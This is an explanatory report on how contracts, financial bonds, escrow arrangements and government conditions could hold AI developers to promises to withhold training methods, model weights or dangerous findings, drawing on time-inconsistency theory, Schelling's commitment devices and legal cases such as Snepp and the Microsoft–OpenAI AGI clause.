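# Outside Enforcement of AI Developers' Promises to Restrict Publication

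## Why would an AI developer need outsiders to enforce its promise not to publish?

Decisions about whether to publish AI research rest mostly with the handful of companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a company may promise to publish freely for now, but to withhold or delay certain methods, findings, code or model weights, or limit who can see them, once its systems become dangerous. The company gives up little when it makes this promise but much more when it has to keep it, and by then it may prefer to publish. An outside party with leverage over the company's money, or with the legal power to stop publication, could make the company more likely to keep its promise. A board or charter might do the same from inside the company, but the people who want to publish may also have the power to replace the board or amend the charter.

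AI developers already face the decision to withhold. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that there was alarm among staff at both companies about models they think are too powerful ever to release. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. Employees' fear doesn't measure the danger, but they are the people who would have to keep quiet.

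### What a developer can withhold

Training methods are the techniques a developer uses to make a system more capable. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the system without the developer's permission. A developer may also have test results showing dangerous capabilities, such as a model giving useful help with a weapon. It may also know of specific hazards, such as an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, that a reader could exploit using little more than the published description.

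Scientific insights, code and model weights help different people when published. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A strong scientific insight helps skilled groups that had not quite reached it. Code helps less skilled groups, since skilled ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford the training. A developer can therefore withhold one of these and release another. In 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions for some months because it was concerned that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews.

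### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, in which a promise that is best to make today is no longer best to keep when it falls due. The standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and its simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses there and announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere, but they can see that once the houses stand, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build, and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. A government wants to promise the inventor a monopoly before an invention exists, but society would do better to let everyone copy the invention once it does.

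The argument has a compact mathematical form. A policymaker chooses π₁ now and π₂ later. The public responds with x₁ and x₂, according to the response functions X₁ and X₂, and the result for society is S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened. A policymaker who decides afresh takes it as given and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A policymaker who could settle π₂ in advance would add a further term to the left-hand side:

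∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's behaviour through people's expectations. The two choices coincide only if this effect is zero or if today's behaviour makes no difference to the outcome.

For an AI developer, π₂ is the later decision to publish or keep quiet, and x₁ is whatever others do in the meantime because they rely on its promise. A legislature may put off a restrictive law, a rival may hold back a paper of its own, and safety-minded researchers may take jobs at the company. The developer gets these benefits before it has to keep the promise. When that time comes, it has only the present costs and benefits of publishing left to weigh.

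The flood plain example also applies to the developer's own staff. Researchers who join a laboratory that publishes will build careers on the expectation that it will go on publishing. When the time comes to stop, their half-finished papers will be a reason to continue, just as houses already built on a flood plain are a reason for a government to protect it.

A developer can break its promise without bad faith or short-sightedness, because nothing makes it give weight later to expectations that people have already acted on. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers should not have discretion, but not because they are "stupid or evil". The policymaker in their analysis takes the whole future into account and still faces this problem. They recommend a rule simple enough that everyone can see a deviation, and arrangements that make the rule slow to change. For monetary and tax policy, they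 suggest that new rules take effect only after a two-year delay. A developer that can rewrite its publication policy in an afternoon lacks this protection.

### The appeal of "open now, closed later"

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, explains why a developer would promise not to publish. In the short term, Bostrom finds, almost any increase in openness looks good, because ideas and software cost next to nothing to copy and giving them away lets more people use them. But in the long term, if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them reach the final stage of the race close together.

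On this argument, a close race "removes the option of pausing". Bostrom imagines a control mechanism that needs six months of extra work after the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can take the six months and stay ahead, but one whose nearest rival is three weeks behind would lose the lead by doing so, perhaps to someone less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises with any safety measure that makes a system slower or weaker.

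It seems that a developer could avoid the problem by choosing when to stop publishing. If dangerous AI is still reasonably far off, whatever a developer publishes today would have spread anyway by the time it matters. Bostrom therefore allows that a project might start open, collect the near-term benefits, and switch to a closed policy at the right moment. This policy would suit a young company especially well, because it gains goodwill and recruits now and doesn't have to restrict publication until later.

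The plan has two weaknesses. First, its premise was easier to accept in 2016 than it is now, when staff at leading laboratories are already worried about finished models. Second, a developer that can change its policy once can change it again. Bostrom argues that a developer that keeps the option of closing cannot use its present openness as a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. The same reasoning applies to a promise to close later if the developer keeps the option of staying open. Bostrom also expects openness to create some lock-in, through a cultural norm or commitments that are hard to back out of, so years of free publication may make the switch harder. OpenAI did become more secretive despite its name, but closing when it suits a company does not show that the company would also close against its interests.

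### What pulls for and against publication

Recruitment is probably the steadiest pressure to publish. Researchers show their ability through papers and conference talks, and Bostrom expects this motive to be strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from being noticed. A laboratory that wants to hire them has reason to let them publish, even if it thinks publication is bad for the public.

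Google DeepMind offers some evidence of what happens when a developer restricts publication without outside enforcement. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reposts a Financial Times report, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a process in which researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that one researcher told the newspaper a ban on publishing is "a career killer", and that the restrictions were a direct reason for some people to leave. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, according to Zeki, a research firm that tracks AI talent, 25% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's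 main attractions. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish one, because pay or a change in what the laboratory works on could also explain many of the departures.

Credit and marketing are further reasons to publish. A paper lets managers compare their research with the outside world's, and it brings what Bostrom calls "prestige and glory". A developer may also publish to undercut its rivals. Bostrom notes that a firm can profit from giving an idea away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a software company gives away a program and sells the support. A developer that earns its money from advertising or cloud computing could release weights for similar reasons, and damage competitors that depend on selling access to theirs.

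Trade secrecy, by contrast, discourages publication, and for some material it is enough without a promise. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one DeepMind researcher says in the report that Slashdot reposted. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the neural-network design behind today's language models. But the material that companies keep secret for commercial reasons differs from the material that publication restraint is meant to cover. According to ITdaily, DeepMind's management also stopped papers that showed its Gemini models in a poor light against competitors, and some that revealed weaknesses in other firms' systems, for fear of looking hostile. Withholding such papers may protect only the company, and it can keep back safety findings that Bostrom thinks developers should almost always share.

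An outside enforcer has work to do only where the pull toward publication wins. The likely pattern is as follows.

| Material | Pull toward publishing | Pull toward silence | Where a promise needs enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Credit, recruitment | Trade secrecy, while the method gives a lead | Once the lead has gone, or when key staff threaten to leave |
| Model weights | Undercutting rivals, attracting outside programmers | Income from selling access | At developers that earn little from access, often those running behind |
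| Results showing dangerous capabilities | Marketing, a wish to warn others | Embarrassment, fear of regulation | For details that would let a reader repeat the result |
| Specific hazards such as software flaws | Credit for the discovery | Little commercial value in silence | In most cases, until a repair exists |

A developer that promises to keep its best training methods secret has promised very little, since it would have kept them secret anyway. A promise is worth checking when keeping it requires the company to give something up.

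### How a promise becomes binding

A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that leaves someone worse off for breaking a promise, or makes breaking it impossible. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic account of the idea. His later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, describes how he thought of it in graduate school and then saw it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

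The best-known example in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves nothing, because the seller knows it is untrue. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would now gain the buyer $1,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can see that the buyer really won't go higher.

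Schelling then points out that the seller can defeat the scheme by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party does better to accept, because if it refuses, the seller will take the $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. A contract of this sort therefore only moves the negotiation to somebody else. It holds if the third party is out of reach, if there are so many third parties that buying them all off costs too much, or if the third party's business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A developer that wants to publish will be in the seller's position, looking for whoever can release it from its promise.

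The buyer in the house purchase used commitment against an opponent, whereas a developer that promises to restrict publication wants other people to rely on the promise. Schelling describes this kind of commitment with a phrase from company law, the "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign contracts, because others would have no reason to rely on its promises. Publication promises usually lack this legal backing because they benefit the public at large, which has signed nothing and may have no standing in court.

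Reputation can serve as the pledge instead, but only if both the promise and the outcome are public. Schelling warns that this doesn't work when the outcome is by its nature hard to observe. Vague wording also weakens the pledge, because it gives someone who wants to back out an excuse, ideally a reinterpretation under which the original commitment never applied. For a developer, the weak point is the trigger, the observable condition, such as a test result, that brings the promised restriction into force. A trigger like "when our systems become dangerous" can always be disputed. Schelling advises attaching a commitment to something visible, even if it is a little arbitrary, and breaking a large undertaking into a series of small ones, so that each side can test the other before much is at stake.

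*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the same choice of tools for states. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not overrun them if AI gave it the means, and separates costly signals, which reveal or alter a government's incentives, from foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared act difficult or impossible. Publication is hard to foreclose. A custodian could lock up a set of weights, but the people who devised a training method remember it and may take it to another employer. Most outside devices therefore have to deter a breach by making the developer worse off if it publishes.

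### The arithmetic of a breach

How large must that cost be? For a company that weighs expected gains and losses, the condition is

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the promise.

Suppose that publishing a withheld result would gain a developer $10 million through new business and easier hiring, net of what it loses by giving up the secret, and that outsiders have a one-in-two chance of detecting the breach. With a $15 million penalty, the expected loss is $7.5 million, so the developer still comes out $2.5 million ahead by publishing. The penalty must exceed $20 million to make keeping the promise the more profitable choice. If the chance of detection falls to one in ten, the penalty must exceed $100 million.

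The chance of detection here has to mean the chance that a breach is actually penalized. If the enforcer acts on only half of the breaches it detects, a one-in-two chance becomes one in four, and the required penalty doubles to more than 40. The gain from a breach can also grow. A developer might post a financial bond of 25, which it forfeits if it breaks the promise, when the expected gain is 10. That is enough at even odds, but if the result turns out to be worth 50 by the time the promise falls due, the bond should have been above 100. This is another case of time inconsistency, in which the bond is too small because the parties set it before the temptation grew.

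Anyone can see that a developer has published a paper or released downloadable weights, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether the trigger had already occurred, or whether the paper contains the forbidden part of the method. Other ways of spreading ideas are much less visible. Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important channel, and a developer can also tell a favoured customer or partner in private.

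The formula is also limited by how much a developer can forfeit. In Schelling's example, a contractor without assets to pay damages may be unable to make a binding promise at all, and a start-up with few assets could have the same problem. Even a very large penalty can only deter publication, since no payment can make a method or a set of weights secret again once it is public.

### Objections to restraint itself

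Enforcement is worthwhile only if withholding research does some good. One objection is that publication helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this is often true in computer security. Programmers can usually write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less than it seems to. Several AI researchers applied this reasoning to language models after OpenAI held back GPT-2. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous, and later argued that they were dangerous and that developers should be more open for that reason.

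Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the reasoning from computer security applies to AI. Much misuse of AI exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's useful habit of recognising one another by voice. Software that detects AI output helps less than one might hope. When the makers of Grover, a system that writes fake news articles, filtered its output through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They do not consider the wider benefits of open science, so a paper could harm security on balance and still be worth publishing.

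That seems the better view for training methods and weights, but it is weaker for one item in the table, the flaws an AI system finds in ordinary software. These can be patched as easily as any other software flaws, so the case for telling defenders quickly applies in full. A sensible promise would delay publication of such findings rather than prevent it permanently.

The other main objection is that restraint works only until someone else finds or publishes the same thing. For example, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same and that withholding the weights was futile.

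Shevlane and Dafoe give two answers. First, they say the objection tends to consider only the most capable wrongdoers. A state's disinformation agency might rebuild a model from the published paper, but many smaller groups could not, and few people outside the research community would have had the original idea. Second, they reject the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, because every laboratory can make it, and if all of them act on it, the result is published immediately. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

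This argument is ethically persuasive, but companies may not act on it. A developer that expects a rival's paper next month would lose the credit and gain no safety by waiting, so it is most tempted to break the promise when keeping it achieves least. Delay can still be valuable. In Bostrom's example, six months were enough to finish the control mechanism, and a shorter time may be enough to repair software. But if a promise binds only one company, the delay lasts no longer than that company's lead over the next.

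### Five tests for an outside device

An outside device can hold a developer to its promise only if it meets five conditions.

1. The firm cannot cancel the device alone. It should also be unable to buy its release cheaply from whoever holds the power to grant it, as the seller could in Schelling's story.
2. Breach is visible. Outsiders can tell that the trigger has occurred and that the developer has released something the promise covers.
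3. The penalty exceeds the gain, after allowing for the chance of detection, and does so at the date when the promise falls due as well as at the date of signing.
4. Someone is willing and entitled to enforce. A regulator with the power but no appetite for a fight fails this test, and so does an angry public with no standing to sue.
5. The device covers rivals who could publish the same result, or at least enough of them to make the delay worth having.

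## Can a contract or a financial bond keep a developer from publishing?

The simplest way to let an outsider enforce a developer's promise is for the two to sign a contract. Courts already enforce promises of silence against former intelligence officers and newspapers, so a promise to withhold a training method or a set of weights would not be new in law. A contract can define a breach precisely and name someone entitled to sue. But damages usually come after the information is out, and the parties can agree to cancel the contract.

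### What a court needs

A contract needs a counterparty, an identifiable person or organisation to whom the developer made the promise. A public announcement usually has none. The counterparty must also give something in exchange (consideration), such as a research grant or cheap computing power. The contract has to describe a breach clearly enough for a judge to recognise one, and the law has to offer a remedy worth the expense of suing.

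Courts sometimes relax the requirement of an exchange. In 1982 Dan Cohen, a campaign worker in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging court records about a rival candidate after they promised him anonymity. Two newspapers printed his name anyway, and he lost his job. Minnesota's highest court found no contract, but in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not shield the newspapers from a claim based on his reliance on their promise. Cohen eventually recovered $200,000.

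A researcher who took a job because of a developer's promise, or a rival that held back its own paper, might bring a similar claim. But the award would reflect the claimant's own loss, which could be much smaller than the harm to the public.

Defining a breach is harder. A usable clause would name the test, the score that triggers the restriction and the organisation that runs the test. It would also cover subsidiaries, conference talks and private disclosure to customers. A duty to submit papers on listed subjects to a reviewer some weeks before publication is the easiest to enforce, because the court only has to check whether the manuscript arrived.

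### Injunctions, agreed damages and deposits

An injunction, a court order to do something or refrain from it, is the only contract remedy that can stop a publication. A developer that disobeys one risks punishment for contempt. US judges normally grant injunctions only where money would be an inadequate remedy, so a promise not to publish is a good candidate. But the counterparty has to reach the court in time to prevent publication.

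In June 2020, the US government tried and failed to use a contract to stop the publication of a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser. The judge thought Bolton had probably broken his agreement to wait for official clearance, but refused the injunction because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies and an injunction could no longer achieve anything. A developer can release a model's weights with much less warning than a publisher gives when it ships books.

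After a developer publishes, the only remedy left is money. Damages work well when they can buy a substitute. If a builder abandons a house, for example, the owner can use the damages to hire another builder. But money can't make a published secret confidential again, and the people whom a published method later harms may not be parties to the contract.

The parties can try to deter a breach by fixing the damages in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. This conflicts with deterrence, which requires a payment larger than the developer's gain. Suppose a contract requires a developer to pay a charity $100 million for publishing a method. The charity might lose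 nothing from the publication, so the developer would have a good argument that the sum is a penalty.

English law is more permissive. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum owed for breaking a promise was out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the promise kept. A charity whose purpose is to prevent the misuse of AI could probably show such an interest.

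A deposit is more practical than agreed damages because nobody has to collect the money after a breach. However, the penalty rule still partly applies. The *Restatement* also limits recovery on a bond to the loss that the breach caused, and a developer could sue to get the rest back. A funder may be able to avoid this problem by paying the developer for each year it doesn't publish and withholding the next payment if it does. Courts have less reason to call that a penalty, although someone has to fund the payments.

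### The lifelong promises of intelligence staff

The best-tested contracts restricting publication are those between US intelligence agencies and their staff. They require prepublication review, in which an outside body examines a manuscript before it appears and can demand changes. Frank Snepp signed such an agreement when he joined the CIA in 1968, promising to publish nothing about the agency without its approval, even after he left. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, an account of the fall of Saigon, without submitting it. The government sued him for skipping the review, though it did not allege that the book contained secrets.

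In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court gave the government all the profits from Snepp's book through a constructive trust, which treated him as if he had been holding the money for the government from the start. An appeals court had limited the government to seeking token or punitive damages. The Supreme Court thought token damages would deter no one, and that a trial over punitive damages might force the government to reveal the secrets it wanted to protect. Taking the profits required no proof of harm and made Snepp "disgorge the benefits of his faithlessness". An author who obtained clearance could still publish without fear of liability.

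Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenting justices, objected that the profits did not come from any confidential information and that the court was enforcing a kind of prior restraint, a government rule that stops speech before it occurs.

*Snepp* shows that a duty to submit work for review can be enforced where a breach of secrecy would be hard to prove in court. But the remedy, taking the profits, deters only authors who care about the money, because the penalty is no larger than the financial gain. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked secret surveillance files in 2013, published his memoir in 2019 without submitting it. The government won a judgment for more than $5 million, but people could still read the book. The remedy would be even weaker against an AI developer, because a research paper earns no royalties. The company benefits through hiring and prestige,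 which a court could hardly trace and confiscate.

The agreements also show what happens when the reviewer has too much power. In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former officials challenged the review systems of four agencies, complaining of vague standards, long delays and cuts that had little to do with security. One of them, Mark Fallon, said the Defense Department had held his book on prisoner interrogation for months and then required more than a hundred deletions. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that the five had standing to sue but ruled against them, because under *Snepp* the restrictions only had to be reasonable. Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, law professors who had served in government, had already argued in *The Government's Prepublication Review Process Is Broken* (2015) that the system was too broad and too slow.

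A private contract could avoid some of this by limiting review to a short list of subjects and setting a deadline after which the reviewer's silence counts as approval. The deadline matters especially in AI, where an eight-month delay could make a paper worthless. Government research contracts can contain similar review clauses, but the government can also rely on its own legal powers.

### Paying satellite companies to keep pictures back

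A customer can also pay a company not to publish. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the US government bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's pictures of the country for a reported $1.9 million a month. Ikonos was then the sharpest commercial imaging satellite. The government could have tried to restrict the imaging under the company's operating licence, since US licences allow such limits for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Buying the pictures gave the company a reason to cooperate and avoided a court fight over prior restraint. The arrangement lasted about two months, until the government stopped paying.

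During the 2026 war with Iran, the government got a similar result by asking. Planet Labs, a Californian company that photographs most of the Earth's land every day, delayed its pictures of the region first by 96 hours and then by 14 days, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that on 4 April the company told customers it would withhold the pictures indefinitely. The hold covered pictures taken from 9 March onward. In its email, which The Wire quotes, Planet called the change a move to "managed access", which means releasing sensitive material only to vetted users through a gatekeeper.

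KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, stresses that the government requested the hold and did not order it. According to The Free Press Journal, a competitor, Vantor, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, but Vantor too was limiting who could request pictures of areas where US and allied forces were operating.

Planet restored its Middle East pictures in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but restrictions were in force again by November. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report, describes limits covering wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Both companies depend heavily on government contracts, which probably explains why a request was enough. A customer that can decline to renew a large contract has leverage similar to a bond, and can use it without a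 court finding a breach.

A customer can use this kind of leverage for any purpose. Officials said that Iran could use the pictures to target US forces, although Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any US company. The pictures had also shown more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted, as well as strikes on Iranian schools and homes. A government that was an AI developer's largest customer might similarly press the developer to withhold findings that embarrassed the government, whether or not they were dangerous.

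The restrictions also failed to keep the damage to the bases secret, because outside suppliers still provided images. Iranian state-affiliated media published their own satellite pictures, and *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post used 128 of them to document damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. The newspaper checked 109 of the pictures against images from a European civil satellite programme. Investigators in Gaza, however, still lost the detail they needed to identify damaged buildings and the weapons used on them.

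### The people who signed can cancel

The central weakness of using a contract to solve time inconsistency is that the parties can later agree to undo it. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration* (1919) that "those who make a contract may unmake it," and that they can change a clause forbidding changes like any other clause. A developer that would rather publish can pay the counterparty to consent, as the seller does in Schelling's example, and the contract then ends without any breach.

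The counterparty may also simply lose interest in enforcement. In June 2021 the Justice Department, under a new administration, dropped its lawsuit against Bolton.

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is a rare visible example of such a renegotiation in AI. From 2019, OpenAI licensed to Microsoft only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is too loose for a commercial contract. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes attempts to make it more precise, including a reported 2023 version that defined AGI as OpenAI systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits.

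In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new arrangement. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's "research" until an independent expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI (2025) defined "research" as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems. This left out model weights and architecture, to which Microsoft kept separate rights. The arrangement comes close to a promise to restrict publication once systems become dangerous, because access to training methods would end when outside experts confirmed that AI had passed a threshold. However, it protected OpenAI's commercial interests, and only Microsoft stood to lose access. Under the announced terms, the panel could also only check a declaration of AGI that OpenAI had already made.

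OpenAI also said that, under the October agreement, it was "now able to release open weight models" that met certain capability criteria. The wording suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases in some way, and that the two companies relaxed the restriction when it suited them.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. Under the latest announced terms, which Microsoft set out on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are subject to a total cap and run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this phrase as the end of the AGI clause. That reading is convincing for the payments, which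 under the October terms would have lasted until the panel verified AGI, but less certain for the research methods, because the April announcement mentions neither them nor the panel. The public therefore doesn't know whether Microsoft still has access to those methods, or what would end that access.

The panel arrangement the companies announced lasted at most six months before they changed it. Neither company acted improperly in doing so. Both presumably gained, and Microsoft, which owned roughly 27% of OpenAI in October, had a financial interest in its success. An outside panel can make a trigger harder to dispute, but it can keep the trigger in the contract only if it also has the right to refuse amendments.

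### Making release harder

American law offers a partial answer to Cardozo. A contract can name outsiders as its intended beneficiaries and give them the right to enforce it. According to the *Restatement*, if the contract also bars the signatories from changing the duty owed to those outsiders, a later agreement between the signatories cannot alter that duty. The developer then also needs a release from the beneficiaries, so the choice of beneficiaries matters a great deal.

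A developer could make its promise to several thousand customers or scientists, on terms that release it only if each of them consents. It would then have to buy out every one of them. Corporate bonds have a similar protection. Under the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a company generally cannot take away a bondholder's right to be paid on time without that bondholder's consent, even if all the others agree. The drawback is that each person has little reason to pay for a lawsuit that would benefit everyone. Bond investors deal with this by having a trustee act for them, and a publication contract would need one too, with money set aside for legal costs.

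Another option is a beneficiary that publication would harm. The right choice depends on the material. If an AI system finds a flaw in a piece of software, the software's maker wants the flaw kept secret until it has a repair ready, and would readily enforce the promise until then. A competitor that sells access to its own models would lose business if the developer gave away comparable weights, so it would enforce a promise to withhold them. It would be a poor choice to enforce a promise to withhold training methods, because it would want to read them.

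Contracts between rivals bring other difficulties. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a deal between the two companies reached the contracts stage but then fell through. Competition law is another obstacle. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. The suit has not yet established anything about the law, but lawyers for any two developers that promised each other not to publish would have to consider it.

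The developer could also give a deposit to an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds money and pays it out under fixed instructions. Ordinary escrow agreements let the two sides change the instructions together, which would bring back the original problem. An irrevocable agreement would remove that power and have the agent pay only on a decision from a named judge of breach. A bank or trust company that regularly provides escrow services has a reputation to protect, so it is much like the third party in Schelling's house purchase who never renegotiates.

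An irrevocable agreement could also block publication of a finding that turns out to be harmless or that defenders urgently need. The agreement should therefore have an end date and allow whoever judges breaches to permit early publication for reasons listed in advance.

### What a hostage has to be worth

Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied how firms make agreements that courts cannot fully enforce, set out the theory of such deposits in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He calls the deposit a hostage. In his model, a supplier has to spend an amount k on equipment that is useless for any other customer, and then a further amount v to make the goods. The price is k + v. Without a hostage, the buyer can cancel after the supplier has built the equipment and leave it with the loss. Now let the buyer put up a hostage worth h, which it forfeits if it cancels. The buyer will take delivery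 whenever the goods are worth more to it than

k + v − h.

If h equals k, this equals v. The buyer then cancels only when the goods are worth less than the cost of finishing them, which is when cancelling leaves the two sides better off in total.

If the aim is for a developer to publish only when the benefit exceeds the harm to others, a publication bond should equal that harm. Nobody can estimate the harm with much confidence in advance. Deterring publication altogether requires only an estimate of the developer's own gain, which is easier to make.

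Williamson also saw that the holder of a hostage may look for an excuse to keep it. The best hostage is therefore one that the giver values highly but the recipient has no use for. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because the recipient is less likely to want to keep her. Money is a poor hostage by this standard because everybody wants it, so the recipient of a bond needs to be chosen as carefully as its size.

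### A worked bond

Suppose that a developer promises to withhold a method for five years and expects to gain $20 million by publishing it. If it breaks the promise, the judge will find a breach with probability p. If it keeps the promise, there is still a probability q that the judge will wrongly find one, perhaps because a former employee leaked the method or another laboratory discovered it independently. A developer that publishes expects to gain G − pB, where G is its gain and B is the bond. A developer that keeps quiet expects to lose qB. Silence is the better choice when

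B > G / (p − q).

False findings therefore cost honest developers money and weaken the deterrent, since a developer that may lose its bond anyway has less reason to keep its promise. The figures below assume a gain of $20 million.

| Judge of breach | Penalty after a real breach | Penalty after no breach | Bond must exceed | Expected loss of an honest developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 5% | $26.7 million | $1.3 million |
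| Careless | 80% | 30% | $40 million | $12 million |
| Demands strong proof | 50% | 1% | $40.8 million | $0.4 million |

The careless judge and the strict judge require bonds of almost the same size, but an honest developer expects to lose about thirty times as much under the careless one. If no accurate judge is available, it is better to demand strong proof and a larger bond. Locking up the deposit also costs the developer money, about $6 million over the five years if $40.8 million earns three percentage points a year less than it could elsewhere. A developer will volunteer only if being trusted is worth more to it than these costs combined.

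The judge should be a small panel with technical knowledge, appointed by an outside body and paid the same fee whatever it decides. The money should stay in escrow until any appeal is over. If the counterparty stood to receive the money, it would have a reason to allege breaches or to settle privately for a share. If all of the money went to an unconnected charity, there might be nobody willing to bring a case. A reasonable compromise would be to pay legal costs and a modest reward to whoever proves the breach, and give the rest to a cause that neither side controls.

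The harder problem is that the developer's gain from publishing can grow after signing. A clause requiring the developer to add to its deposit does not solve this, because a developer that wants to publish can refuse to pay and lose only the money already in escrow. The deposit has to be large enough at the start to outweigh the largest gain that the parties can foresee.

The bond required could be enormous for the largest companies. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, which valued the whole company at about $500 billion. If releasing a set of weights raised that value by just 1%, or $5 billion, the bond would need to be about $6.7 billion even with an accurate judge. A bond is far more practical for a narrow promise with a limited value, such as keeping a software flaw secret for ninety days.

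## What can a government require, with the developer's consent or without it?

A government has more leverage over an AI developer than a private funder with a bond does. It can attach conditions to money, secret data or computing power that the developer wants, and it can also give the developer orders without its consent. In the United States, however, the Constitution makes it hard for the government to order anyone not to publish. The US government's most forceful recent intervention, a June 2026 order against Anthropic, restricted who could use two AI models but does not appear to have restricted what the company could publish about them.

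### Conditions a developer accepts

A government can get a developer to consent to limits on publication by offering something the developer wants. It might offer a research contract, time on a supercomputer, classified records or help testing a model for dangerous abilities, on condition that the developer asks before disclosing related work. Because the developer receives something in return, its promise has consideration, which a public announcement lacks.

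The US Defense Department can restrict what its contractors publish through a standard clause, number 252.204-7000 in its contracting rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The clause, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information "pertaining to any part of this contract or any program related to this contract" without written approval from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. The contractor must apply at least ten business days before the planned release and specify the information, the medium and the purpose. It must also impose the same duty on its subcontractors. The clause exempts information that is already public and work that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

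Suppose the department pays a developer to adapt a model for military logistics, and the engineers find a cheaper way to train it. The developer would need approval to publish a paper on that method, but probably not to publish one on a method it had discovered a year earlier with its own money. The officer could still argue otherwise, citing the words "any program related to this contract". A developer can therefore keep its most sensitive research outside the clause by doing it separately.

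The clause is strict within its scope. The officer has no deadline for answering, so silence amounts to refusal, and the officer need not show that a release would harm anyone. But the officer can also approve a release, so a developer that regrets its promise has to persuade only one person, who may know little about AI and have no reason to object.

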